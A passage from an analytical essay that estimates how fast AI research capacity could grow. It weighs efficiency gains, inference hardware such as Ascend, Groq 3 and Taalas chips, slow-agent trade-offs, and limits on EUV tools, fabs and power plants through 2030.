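Part of the gap arises because the estimates track different prices. Roodman and Bye use the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so one cheaper model lowers their figure immediately. The market-wide indexes fall only as prices drop across many models. A lab that chooses its models carefully will pay less than the average customer for the same performance, so the indexes may understate how fast prices fall for AI research.

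Profit margins also matter. In Roodman and Bye's data, the price of a level of ability falls 75× a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. A lab that runs its own model never pays that premium, so it doesn't gain any AI researchers when the premium disappears. The later rate is probably the better guide to costs, and after the correction for cheaper chips it is very close to the 3× that Gundlach and colleagues found with a different method.

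Prices can also understate efficiency gains, because a provider that finds a way to serve the same model on half the chips can keep the savings as higher margins. The price of an individual model barely changes after release, falling 10–14% a year before weighting by use.

The benchmarks are another weak point. Developers can often train a small model to match an older, larger one on math problems or multiple-choice questions, but the small model may still be much worse at choosing an experiment or noticing that a result is wrong. Most of the largest price drops involve small models. Benchmark questions can also leak into training data. When Zhu excluded the benchmarks suspected of this, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly rate changed by enough to turn 2.1× into 1.3× if it fell or 3.4× if it rose. Price trends for a given test score are therefore least reliable for the open-ended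 work that AI researchers would have to do.

### Inference capacity and raw computing

Prices aren't the only evidence. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares growth in the world's capacity for agent work with the 2.6× growth in its 8-bit computing power. The ratio is

4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8×,

which covers every gain except raw computing speed.

Most of this one-year gain probably came from hardware rather than software. Li combined chip sales with an index that scores chips on their arithmetic, memory and links to other chips. Because the index rates chips, releasing a smaller or smarter model shouldn't raise it. The scores may still reflect some serving software, since a chip can't do agent work without it.

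The 4.1× yearly growth in memory bandwidth from Epoch AI's earlier study points the same way. It is 1.6 times the growth in 8-bit computing, so memory could account for nearly all of the 1.8×, although the two studies cover different periods.

| Source of the gain | Type | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| More memory bandwidth for each unit of 8-bit computing | Hardware | 1.6× in a year |
| Faster links between chips | Hardware and system design | Part of the remaining 1.1× |
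| Arithmetic with 4-bit numbers | Hardware, plus models that tolerate it | 1.5× from GB200 to GB300 |
| Speculative decoding | Software | 1.6–2×, once |
| Smaller models of equal ability | Software | Outside the 1.8× |

System design can greatly affect how much work AI agents do per unit of electricity. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in Nvidia's own tests, Rubin racks did up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 racks. Rubin has less than three times as much memory bandwidth per chip than GB300, so most of a 30-fold gain must come from elsewhere, and some of it may come from comparing the racks at settings that suit Rubin. Typical gains are likely to be much smaller.

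Better software can also get much more output from existing chips. In November 2026 the company doubleAI had its automated optimizer, Maxwell, rework the code that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's B200 chips. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same chips. At least for that model, this would increase customers' output as much as a year of recent growth in chip sales, without their buying any new chips.

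### The best models keep getting more expensive

A lab trying to make a discovery usually wants the best model available, and falling prices for last year's level of ability don't make the best model cheap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were getting larger and reasoning for longer.

The choice of model can matter more than years of hardware growth. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 would allow. Running the most capable models nonstop, the agents would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, they would match 8 billion. That is 11 to 57 times as many, an increase equal to roughly three to four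 years of growth in chip sales at the recent rate.

This objection is weaker, however, when AI labor is counted in researcher-equivalents rather than hours of work. If only an expensive model can replace a researcher, cheaper models supply no researcher-equivalents, however many of them run. Once a model can replace a researcher, the cost of doing so should start to fall, like the cost of any other fixed level of ability. A lab might still prefer a smarter and more expensive model, but only because it expects more research from the same chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore consider their 25× an underestimate.

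This reply works well for the years after AI can do all of AI research. It is less useful now, when each new model can do tasks its predecessor couldn't and cheaper models that can do the same tasks arrive months later, so efficiency gains mostly increase the amount of easier research that gets done.

### Longer tasks use more tokens

Cheaper tokens don't make a task cheaper if it needs proportionally more of them. Agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data Koparkar cites from OpenRouter, a model marketplace. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

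CatalystNeuro also measures cost per task but finds a 30-fold drop, probably because it follows the cheapest model at each level of ability, while Zhu's index reflects models across the market, many of which now reason at length. Roodman and Bye's costs per question also include reasoning tokens, so rising token use doesn't cancel the gains for a buyer who needs only a fixed level of ability. But most of the evidence comes from short, well-defined tasks and may not apply to research projects that run for days.

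Researchers at AI companies are not using efficiency gains to save money. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. Use that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so this pace must end soon. It seems almost certain that the researchers' output is growing more slowly than their use of agents, which would mean they are using more tokens per unit of research.

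### Efficiency research needs computing too

Finding a better training method usually takes many experiments. Most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. If computing power for experiments stopped growing, adding AI researchers might only lengthen the wait to run them. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on whether extra labor could make up for the lack of computing power.

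Past efficiency gains are another reason to doubt that software would keep improving without new hardware. Tadepalli discusses a study that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Of this, 2,700-fold came from changes that help mainly in large training runs. Only about 2.6-fold, or 1.09× a year, was independent of scale. If computers had stayed at their 2012 level, most of the better algorithms would have helped little. Tadepalli notes that the 1.09× estimate is far below other measures of efficiency progress, and gives it a small weight.

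It may also be too pessimistic about a future halt in hardware growth. Hardware would stop at today's scale or a larger one, and many ideas that work at that scale are probably still undiscovered. Some efficiency work needs very little computing. An engineer, or an AI system such as Maxwell, can test faster serving code on a single server in minutes. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would make sense to devote enormous amounts of AI labor to designing the few most informative ones and analyzing the results.

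The hardware limits how much better serving code can help, though. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 would produce 640,000 tokens a second if the hardware always reached its rated speeds, and that it produces about 400,000 in practice. Perfect code would therefore increase output by about 60% for that model. doubleAI probably achieved a threefold gain because the standard code for a new model starts out much less efficient than it could be. Larger gains have to come from changes to the models, and these do need training runs.

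### How long the gains could last

Past progress also took a fast-growing research workforce. Tadepalli cites one estimate that AI companies almost double their staff each year and another that puts growth at about 140% a year. If keeping efficiency rising 3× a year takes that much hiring, ideas are getting harder to find, and progress would slow once hiring slowed.

AI labor could replace the new hires, which would restore the feedback loop. The physical limits to efficiency are probably far away. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a rough estimate that language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. That suggests plenty of room for improvement, but we can't tell from it how hard the next tenfold gain will be. If there is an even chance that progress accelerates, it is just as likely to fade, and nobody has yet observed either outcome.

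### Low, middle and high estimates

The last column of this table shows how long efficiency gains alone would take to multiply research labor tenfold if efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

| Estimate | Efficiency factor per year | Evidence | Time to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5× | Zhu's index without cheaper chips (1.4×); the bottom of the interval that Tadepalli quotes (1.54×) | 5.7 years |
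| Middle | 3× | Prices of open models, from Gundlach and colleagues; Roodman and Bye's rate after two years, without cheaper chips (3.2×) | 2.1 years |
| High | 9× | Roodman and Bye's overall rate without cheaper chips (8.7×) | 1 year |

The middle estimate has the best support, because two methods that remove most of the effect of profit margins both produce it. The high estimate would require AI research to get cheaper as quickly as answering benchmark questions has, or a feedback loop to begin.

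These factors multiply growth in computing power measured in H100-equivalents. They probably include some of the gain from better memory, since correcting for cheaper computing doesn't remove it. Multiplying by the 1.8× as well would count that part twice. All the price evidence comes from years of fast hardware growth. If that growth slowed sharply, the efficiency factor would probably fall too, and if it stopped completely, even 1.5× might be too high.

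## Whether older process nodes and specialized chips can get around the limits

Better software can get more research from a limited supply of leading-edge chips. Patel's interviewer in March 2026 proposed that AI companies could also use chips from older fabs, or chips that work without HBM. Fabs can make 7 nm chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the finest layers several times, so a shortage of EUV tools would not stop production of these chips.

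### Reopening the 7 nm fabs

The interviewer guessed that the world's 7 nm fabs can process about 150,000 wafers a month, roughly as many as the 3 nm fabs, and that they might add 50 or 100 gigawatts. That rate is 1.8 million wafers a year, which at Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt would supply about 33 gigawatts, even if each 7 nm wafer provided as much capacity as a 3 nm wafer.

The interviewer argued that smaller transistors account for little of Nvidia's progress since the A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Patel puts Blackwell chips at 1,000 to 2,000 trillion. But Blackwell has two processor dies and the A100 has one, so the gain per die is only 1.6–3.2×. Much of the rest of the progress came from using numbers with fewer bits, which take less circuitry to multiply. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers, its successor Hopper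 for 8-bit numbers and Rubin mainly for 4- and 6-bit numbers. A new 7 nm chip could use the same formats.

Patel replied that arithmetic speed is a poor guide, because large models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, for example, has served a model on 160 chips. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about 1 terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about 0.1 terabytes a second between racks. Chips with fewer transistors have to send data over the slower links more often. As evidence, Patel compared Hopper and Blackwell chips running DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second per user. Blackwell was about 20 times as productive, even though both models use 8-bit numbers and don't benefit from Blackwell's 4-bit circuits.

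This example supports the interviewer's argument more than Patel's, because Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node. Nvidia achieved the 20× improvement without smaller transistors, by joining two dies, adding faster memory and linking 72 chips in a rack. Designers could do much of this at 7 nm, though Patel says some of Rubin's features would be impossible at that node.

The gap also depends on how the chips are used. In tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues found that the H200, a Hopper chip with extra memory, was competitive with the B200 per dollar when serving few sessions at once, but fell behind at high volume because it ran short of HBM. On Qwen3.5, the B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as the H100.

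The techniques that made Blackwell productive require HBM and advanced packaging, which are also scarce. Older fabs help most if 3 nm wafers run out while HBM is still available. A 7 nm processor could then reasonably be paired with HBM for writing a model's answers, since the arithmetic units of current chips are often idle during that stage.

Chips made at 7 nm could also need up to three times as much electricity for the same work, since the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100. This weakens the case for using them to save EUV tools. In Patel's figures for a gigawatt of Rubin chips, memory accounts for about 0.85 million of the 2 million EUV passes. Making the processors without EUV would cut the tools needed per gigawatt from 3.5 to about 1.5, but each gigawatt would do at most about a third as much computation. The world would therefore gain nothing by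 replacing 3 nm chips with 7 nm ones, though it could gain by adding 7 nm chips from existing fabs. Patel thinks this may happen if computing becomes valuable enough.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

China is already trying to make AI chips with older tools on a large scale, because export controls keep it from buying EUV machines. Huawei's main chipmaker, SMIC, uses DUV machines for a 7 nm process with 113 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 224 million for TSMC's process for Rubin. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimeters each. Together they have about the same area as an H100 and deliver half its 8-bit speed.

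Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The estimate for Huawei is still higher than the company's earlier target. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, enough for 800,000 two-die chips.

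SMIC's wafer supply does not seem to be what limits Huawei's chip production. To illustrate the effect of defects, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimeters work. At the same defect rate, about 35% of the Ascend 950's dies would work, compared with 18% of the larger dies in its predecessor, the 910C. A wafer has room for about 140 Ascend 950 dies, so about 50 would work. Huawei needs about 2.1 million working dies for this year's Ascend 950s, which would take roughly 3,600 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027.

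Even if the yield were only a quarter as high, these chips would use about a quarter of SMIC's 2026 capacity. Other customers also want that capacity, including the chip designer Cambricon, which Tom's Hardware says is aiming for 500,000 AI chips this year. SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

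Memory is a much tighter limit. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are the 950PR, which doesn't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and another 430,000 are older 910Cs that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Only about 240,000 chips use HBM made in China. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would reach only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's.

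When HBM is available, the older node matters less than these totals imply. The 950DT, the version with HBM, moves 4 terabytes of data a second and may cost about $20,000. Nvidia's B300 moves 8 terabytes a second and costs about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, and one due in late 2026 will link up to 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Chips at opposite ends of the larger system have to share connections, so good performance depends on software that keeps most traffic local. Huawei's software is still immature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, but had to return to Nvidia.

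Better software could get much more out of Ascend chips without a better process node. Epoch AI cites a test on a GB300 rack in which one serving program produced nearly five times as many tokens as another. Linking thousands of chips takes many switches and optical connections, which use extra power. China can accept this added demand more easily than American companies can, because it has spare generating capacity.

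### Memory on the processor

Some chips hold the model in SRAM, a fast type of memory that fabs can build into the processor itself. SRAM needs no HBM and little time to deliver data, but it takes up a lot of silicon. Early chips from the startup Groq held 230 megabytes each. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, so storing one copy would require

500,000 MB ÷ 230 MB ≈ 2,200 chips.

Nvidia made a $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025. Nvidia says its new Groq 3 chip holds 500 megabytes, so 1,000 chips, or about four racks of 256, would be enough to hold 500 gigabytes. ServeTheHome reports that each rack holds 128 gigabytes but can read it at 40,000 terabytes a second, about 70 times the memory bandwidth of a GB200 rack.

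Samsung makes Groq 3 on a 4 nm process. *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip* (Shaik, 2026) reported in August that full-scale production had begun. Groq had reportedly ordered about 15,000 wafers earlier in the year, roughly a quarter of the number of 3 nm wafers needed for one gigawatt of Rubin chips. In a test reported by StorageReview, the system produced 3,401 tokens a second running Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context, about four times the speed of the nearest competitor. However, Gemma is a small model whose weights fit easily in one rack.

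The caches of long-running agents are harder to fit. A coding session with 88,000 tokens of history needs about 3 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of six Groq 3 chips. Nvidia therefore keeps the caches in the HBM of Rubin chips and uses Groq 3 for layers that hold much of the model's weights, as daily.dev describes. The combined system still needs HBM, but no longer has to fetch those weights from it.

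Moving the weights to SRAM helps less as the number of sessions grows. Epoch AI's formulas for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 imply that, for every 1,000 tokens written in each session, fetching the weights takes 868 milliseconds and fetching the cache takes about 5.5 milliseconds per session, if each session has 88,000 tokens of history. Moving all the weights to SRAM would cut the total fetching time from 1,418 to 550 milliseconds with 100 sessions, a 2.6× speedup, but only from 6,368 to 5,500 milliseconds with 1,000 sessions, a 1.16× speedup.

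SRAM therefore does more to speed up a few agents than to support many. That is probably why Nvidia's most impressive claim, which SemiWiki reproduces, is about low-latency service. Nvidia says adding Groq 3 racks to Rubin can produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt with trillion-parameter models.

Cerebras uses a whole wafer as a single chip. Its WSE-3, from 2024, is a 5 nm wafer with 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so one copy of Kimi K2.6 would need 12 wafers before counting caches. Cerebras also works with makers of more conventional chips. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) mentions Cerebras's deal with Amazon's cloud business, and Verdict (2026) reports a collaboration with AMD.

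### Ordinary memory

A designer could instead replace HBM with ordinary DRAM, which would give three or four times as many bits per wafer. But an HBM4 stack provides about 2.5 terabytes a second of bandwidth along 13 millimeters of chip edge, and Patel says DDR5 memory would provide only 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in the same space, or 20 to 40 times less.

DDR5's extra capacity can't make up for its lower bandwidth, because the processor has to read a session's own cache for each token it generates. Suppose a rack has 72 chips, each with edge space for eight HBM4 stacks. With HBM4, the rack can read 1,440 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 470,000 tokens a second if each session has a 3-gigabyte cache. With DDR5 in the same space, the limit is 12,000 to 24,000 tokens a second, however many sessions the memory can hold. A model that reads only part of its cache for each token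 would raise both limits.

Ordinary memory is more useful for prefill, which moves much less data per calculation. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, probably similar to the low-power DRAM in phones, and moves 1.6 terabytes a second. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has similar speeds and that American labs may already be using it for prefill.

Research agents still do a lot of prefill, even with most of their history cached. In a typical coding request that Quilici and colleagues recorded, assuming 5% of the input was new, a chip had to process 4,400 new tokens before the model wrote an answer of about 400. Separate prefill chips can do this work, but they relieve the HBM shortage only partly, because generating the answer, the stage that depends most on HBM, still happens on the other chips.

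### Chips with the model built in

Taalas, a Canadian startup, goes further and builds a model's weights into the circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, co-founder Bajic reports 17,000 tokens a second for a single user on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. He says this is nearly ten times the previous best, with a tenth of the power use and a twentieth of the building cost. The chip, HC1, needs no HBM, advanced packaging or liquid cooling. TSMC makes it on a 6 nm process, an older node closely related to 7 nm.

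Taalas still calls HC1 only a "technology demonstrator." It stores weights in 3 and 6 bits, which makes the model's answers somewhat worse. The next version, HC2, uses standard 4-bit numbers and should hold about 20 billion weights, so a trillion-weight model would need about 50 chips. Taalas planned to deploy a leading model on HC2 this winter. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulation in which several chips run DeepSeek R1 at 12,000 tokens a second per user for 7.6 cents per million tokens.

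A rough calculation suggests how much older fabs could produce this way. Wccftech reports that the DeepSeek configuration uses 30 chips. If the chips are as large as HC1, about 60 fit on a wafer, and if half of them work, each wafer provides enough for one copy of the model. At 12,000 tokens a second per copy, 100,000 wafers would produce 1.2 billion tokens a second, and more if each copy served several users at once. Epoch AI estimates that all the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could produce between 0.5 and 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6. The speeds aren't directly comparable, because Taalas measured HC1 with only 1,000 tokens of input. Agents with long histories would again need somewhere to store their caches.

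The main disadvantage is that the owner can't replace the model built into the chip. Taalas says it needs two months to turn a new model into working hardware, and making large numbers of chips would take longer. Adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, can adjust the built-in model but can't turn it into its successor. Jon Peddie Research points out that Taalas would have had to choose the right model and hope that it still mattered when the chips arrived.

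For work at a fixed level of ability, a built-in model could stay competitive for two to three years if it starts out 10 to 20 times cheaper to run and software makes ordinary chips 3 times as efficient each year. That would be an acceptable life for a cheap chip. But an AI lab usually wants its best model to do research, and that model changes much more often. Built-in models may be better suited to routine parts of research, such as summarizing papers or checking simple results.

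AMD has bought Taalas and plans to combine its technology with AMD's own processors, which could keep the caches in HBM. The purchase closed on November 17 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD has much more money and engineering staff than Taalas for producing such chips in volume, but the technology is still at an early stage, as the table shows.

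| Chip | Process | Memory | Speed | Production in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | SMIC, 7 nm | 128 GB, no HBM | half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic | about 750,000 this year |
| Ascend 950DT | SMIC, 7 nm | 96 or 144 GB of HBM | half an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic | about 320,000 this year |
| Groq 3 | Samsung, 4 nm | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 3,401 tokens/s per user, Gemma 4 31B | mass production |
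| Cerebras WSE-3 | TSMC, 5 nm | 44 GB of SRAM | about 2,000 tokens/s per user, Llama 3.1 8B | in commercial use |
| Taalas HC1 | TSMC, 6 nm | weights in the circuits | 17,000 tokens/s per user, Llama 3.1 8B | demonstrator |

### Whether research agents can be slow

Patel's interviewer suggested that slow tokens could suit agents working on their own if the tokens were cheap. Patel estimated that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model by a factor of 4 to 5 by running it at half speed. But he said nobody wants a slow model, because the most valuable tasks tend to be urgent and a task that takes several hours at full speed would take a day.

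The saving comes from serving more sessions at once, so it depends on how many a rack is already serving. The table applies Epoch AI's formulas to a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 with 88,000 tokens of history per session. It assumes the rack achieves 30% of its rated memory bandwidth, as real racks do. The last column assumes that a task that takes a person one hour requires 100,000 to 1 million tokens, based on GPT-5. The column leaves out time spent running code or waiting for experiments.

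| Sessions at once | Tokens per second, each session | Tokens per second, whole rack | Time for a one-hour human task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 325 | 3,300 | 5–50 minutes |
| 100 | 210 | 21,000 | 8–80 minutes |
| 1,000 | 47 | 47,000 | 35 minutes–6 hours |
| 4,000 | 13 | 52,000 | 2–21 hours |

Going from 10 to 100 sessions produces over six times as many tokens and slows each agent by only a third, which is a better trade-off than Patel describes. Going from 100 to 1,000 produces 2.2 times as many tokens but makes each agent 4.5 times slower. Beyond 1,000, agents get much slower and token output barely increases. A lab can therefore save a lot by giving up very fast agents, but not much by slowing down agents that are already slow.

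Whether the trade helps research depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. Suppose some steps of a project must follow one another, while the lab can divide the rest among any number of agents. Under Patel's terms, the sequential steps take twice as long, but the rest goes about 4.5 times faster. The project finishes sooner if the sequential steps originally took less than about 44% of the time. If the lab instead goes from 100 to 1,000 sessions per rack, that threshold is only about 13%.

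Slow agents would suit the many research tasks that are easy to divide, such as testing hundreds of variations on a training method or searching code for errors. They would also suit projects where most of the time is spent waiting for experiments, since a lab could use the chips it saved to run more experiments. Quilici and colleagues consider very long-running agents a practical use for slow, high-volume service.

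Adding more agents does little to speed up a single agent that is working through a long proof or fixing one bug after another. Writing 25,000 tokens in sequence takes it 125 seconds at 200 tokens a second and about two seconds at 12,000. Labs racing each other would pay a good deal for that extra speed if it gave them a new model weeks earlier.

Chipmakers evidently expect demand for faster token generation. Nvidia and AMD have both spent billions on it, and Nvidia is aiming for up to 1,500 tokens a second for agents that communicate with each other, with no person waiting for the output. But much of the present demand for fast tokens comes from programmers and other people waiting for answers, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers will need. A lab short of chips would probably run a few agents fast on the steps that hold up a project and many more slowly on everything else.

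### What these routes could add by 2030

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If output then grows 1.6–1.8× a year, the rate TSMC's plans would allow once AI's share of wafers stops rising, it will reach roughly 260–320 million in 2030. The capacity that other routes would add looks small by comparison.

Suppose 450,000 wafers a year, a quarter of the 7 nm capacity that Patel's interviewer guessed, went to AI. If each wafer yielded 50 chips, each half as fast as an H100, the total would be about 11 million H100-equivalents. But giving each of those 22 million chips 96 gigabytes of HBM would take more HBM than Nvidia will use in all the chips it produces in 2026, so most of them would have to use ordinary memory and specialize in prefill.

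Epoch AI's optimistic estimate for Huawei is 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. It assumes that Chinese companies process 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. The table's figure for SRAM assumes that about half of the world's AI racks use it and that most of them serve many long sessions at once. The figure for built-in models is little more than a guess, because it depends on whether labs find enough work for models they can't update.

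| Route | Limit it relieves | Limit it worsens | Possible addition in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips with ordinary memory | 3 nm wafers, EUV tools, HBM | electricity | about 4% |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | 3 nm wafers, EUV tools | electricity, China's HBM supply | 4–7% |
| SRAM chips beside HBM chips | HBM bandwidth | 4 and 5 nm wafers | 5–10% |
| Built-in models | HBM, packaging, electricity | demand for older wafers | 0–10% |

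If all four succeeded, they would add about 13–31%, or roughly three to six months of growth at 1.7× a year. Slower inference could add more, perhaps doubling the output of racks that now serve about 100 long sessions each, but a lab can make that change only once. Slower inference also requires more HBM to hold the extra caches, so it would help least if memory capacity limits the number of AI researchers.

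## How fast fabs and power plants could grow in an all-out effort

The limits discussed so far mostly reflect what companies plan to build at a profit. A government that treated AI as a wartime priority, or a few very rich buyers, might pay almost any price for speed. They could guarantee TSMC's sales for years, pay ASML far more than its list price and tell utilities to connect data centers first, but they would still get few additional chips before 2029.

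### Lead times

Patel puts the lead time for the quickest fabs, from order to output, at two years. If a government approved a fab in January 2027, builders might finish it in January 2029. The first wafers would take about three months to process, and the chips would then need packaging, servers and a powered building. The chips would start running AI in the second half of 2029, so growth through 2028 depends almost entirely on fabs that companies have already started.

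Rationing existing chip production would be faster than building new fabs. In the Second World War the US government turned car factories over to military production, and today it could press chipmakers to serve AI customers first. Moving every 3 nm phone wafer to AI would add roughly 40% to one year's new capacity, but the switch can be made only once.

Buyers can also pay to reserve equipment early. People who foresaw the energy shortage reserved gas turbines and now charge a premium for them. Patel suggests someone could try the same with ASML, paying $1 billion for the right to buy ten EUV tools two years later, though he doubts ASML would agree. This would change who gets the tools but not how many exist, unless ASML took the offer as a reason to expand.

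### Lithography tools

ASML sold 48 EUV tools in 2025, according to The Information. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company can make its planned 30% yearly increases without building new cleanrooms. JPMorgan analysts cited in Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* say ASML is looking for ways to make more than 110 in 2028, which would be growth of 1.3× a year from 2025.

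ASML may therefore pass Patel's figure for 2030 two years early, so the limit was less strict than it looked. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

Extra money would help some parts of the machine more than others. The light source, made by ASML's San Diego subsidiary Cymer, fires three laser pulses at each droplet of tin to make it give off EUV light. A stronger source exposes wafers faster, and ASML can upgrade some machines that customers already own. If the average tool became a third faster over four years, exposure capacity would grow about 7% a year without any more mirrors.

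Mirror production is harder to speed up. Making 110 tools a year takes about 2,000 mirrors, at 18 per tool, compared with roughly 860 in 2025. Each mirror has many extremely thin coatings, and a small defect in one of them can spoil it. Zeiss has few specialists in this work, and no other industry has many people with the same skills. Zeiss can offer higher wages, but it still has to train most of its new staff.

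Suppose that the world had 275 EUV tools, the middle of Patel's range, at the start of 2026, and that ASML ships 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. The table shows what happens if an all-out effort then raises ASML's output faster.

| ASML's output after 2028 | Tools shipped in 2030 | Tools in place at the end of 2030 | Yearly growth in tools, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 30% a year | 186 | 864 | 1.26× |
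| Grows 50% a year | 248 | 948 | 1.29× |
| Doubles every year | 440 | 1,195 | 1.37× |

Doubling output every year would give the world only 38% more tools by the end of 2030 than growth of 30% a year, because 535 tools will already be in place at the end of 2028, before the effort raises output. Doubling would also require nearly 8,000 mirrors in 2030. Even growth of 50% a year is optimistic, since Zeiss would have to make about five times as many mirrors in 2030 as in 2025.

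Machines that generate EUV light or X-rays with particle accelerators could avoid the problem, and several companies are trying to build them. Patel thinks they could eventually disrupt the industry, but sees very little chance of a simple, easily mass-produced version by 2030.

### Logic and memory fabs

Extra money helps most in building cleanrooms, because contractors can work around the clock, prefabricate sections and put up shells before anyone has ordered the chips. The rooms must still be very clean. Patel says a fab replaces all its air every three seconds because a few particles can ruin a chip. Installing the tools then takes many months, and engineers have to adjust thousands of process steps until enough chips work.

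TSMC's plans imply growth of 1.25–1.4× a year in leading-edge wafers. With unlimited money, TSMC could build enough cleanrooms to house every tool ASML ships. To grow much faster than those shipments allow, it would have to design processes that need fewer EUV exposures.

Memory makers depend less on ASML. Patel estimates that EUV accounts for about 28% of the cost of a 3 nm wafer but less than 20% of the cost of a DRAM wafer. The companies that make most of the other tools, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, have simpler supply chains and are already expanding. Memory makers' main problem is still that they have nowhere to put more tools until their new fabs open.

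DRAM makers can't quickly expand into logic fabs, because converting one to DRAM takes a long time. Even moving a DRAM fab to the next generation means changing many of its tools. DRAM output is growing about 1.25–1.35× a year. An emergency program might raise that to 1.5× from 2029, which would bring average annual growth from 2026 to 2030 to about 1.4×.

### Power plants

Some power equipment takes as long to get as a fab takes to build. In mid-2025, the wait for a large transformer was about two and a half years. Patel's interviewer recalled Musk saying that the waiting list for one kind of turbine blade ran beyond 2030. A rich buyer can pay to move up these lists, but factories still need time to train workers and add casting and winding equipment.

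Buyers can also use generators driven by piston engines. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report from April, gives US examples of car plants that were retooled in 6 to 10 months. Ford converted a plant in Louisville from combustion vehicles to electric ones in 8 to 10 months. Makers of piston engines could probably switch to generators about as quickly, since they would still be making engines. Data centers can go up quickly too. Amazon built one in eight months, which is far shorter than the lead time for chips.

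Solar power has the best record of fast growth. China's National Energy Administration counted about 87 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2022, 217 in 2023 and 277 in 2024. Annual installations grew 2.5× in 2023 and 1.3× in 2024, an average of 1.8× a year. This is a fair comparison for power supply, because solar panels are identical and many factories can make them, but a poor one for leading-edge chips, because one company supplies the critical machine.

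Solar panels produce nothing at night, so AI companies would need batteries, gas plants or both. Running 100 gigawatts around the clock on solar alone would take roughly 15 hours of storage, or 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produces about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, most of which already have other buyers. Running gas generators at night would considerably reduce the need for batteries.

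The growth of China's whole power system gives a rough upper bound on the pace of power plant construction. China added over 500 gigawatts in 2025 to a system of more than 3,300, an increase of about 15%. AI's electricity use can grow much faster than the grid because it is a small part of the world's total. If the United States and its allies matched China's 2025 pace from 2027 through 2030, they would add about 2,000 gigawatts of capacity. Running at a fifth of their rated output on average, the new plants would supply 400 gigawatts continuously. If all of that power went to AI, it could run 320 gigawatts of chips after losses and cooling. Spare grid capacity at the top of the Duke University range could support another 100 gigawatts of chips.

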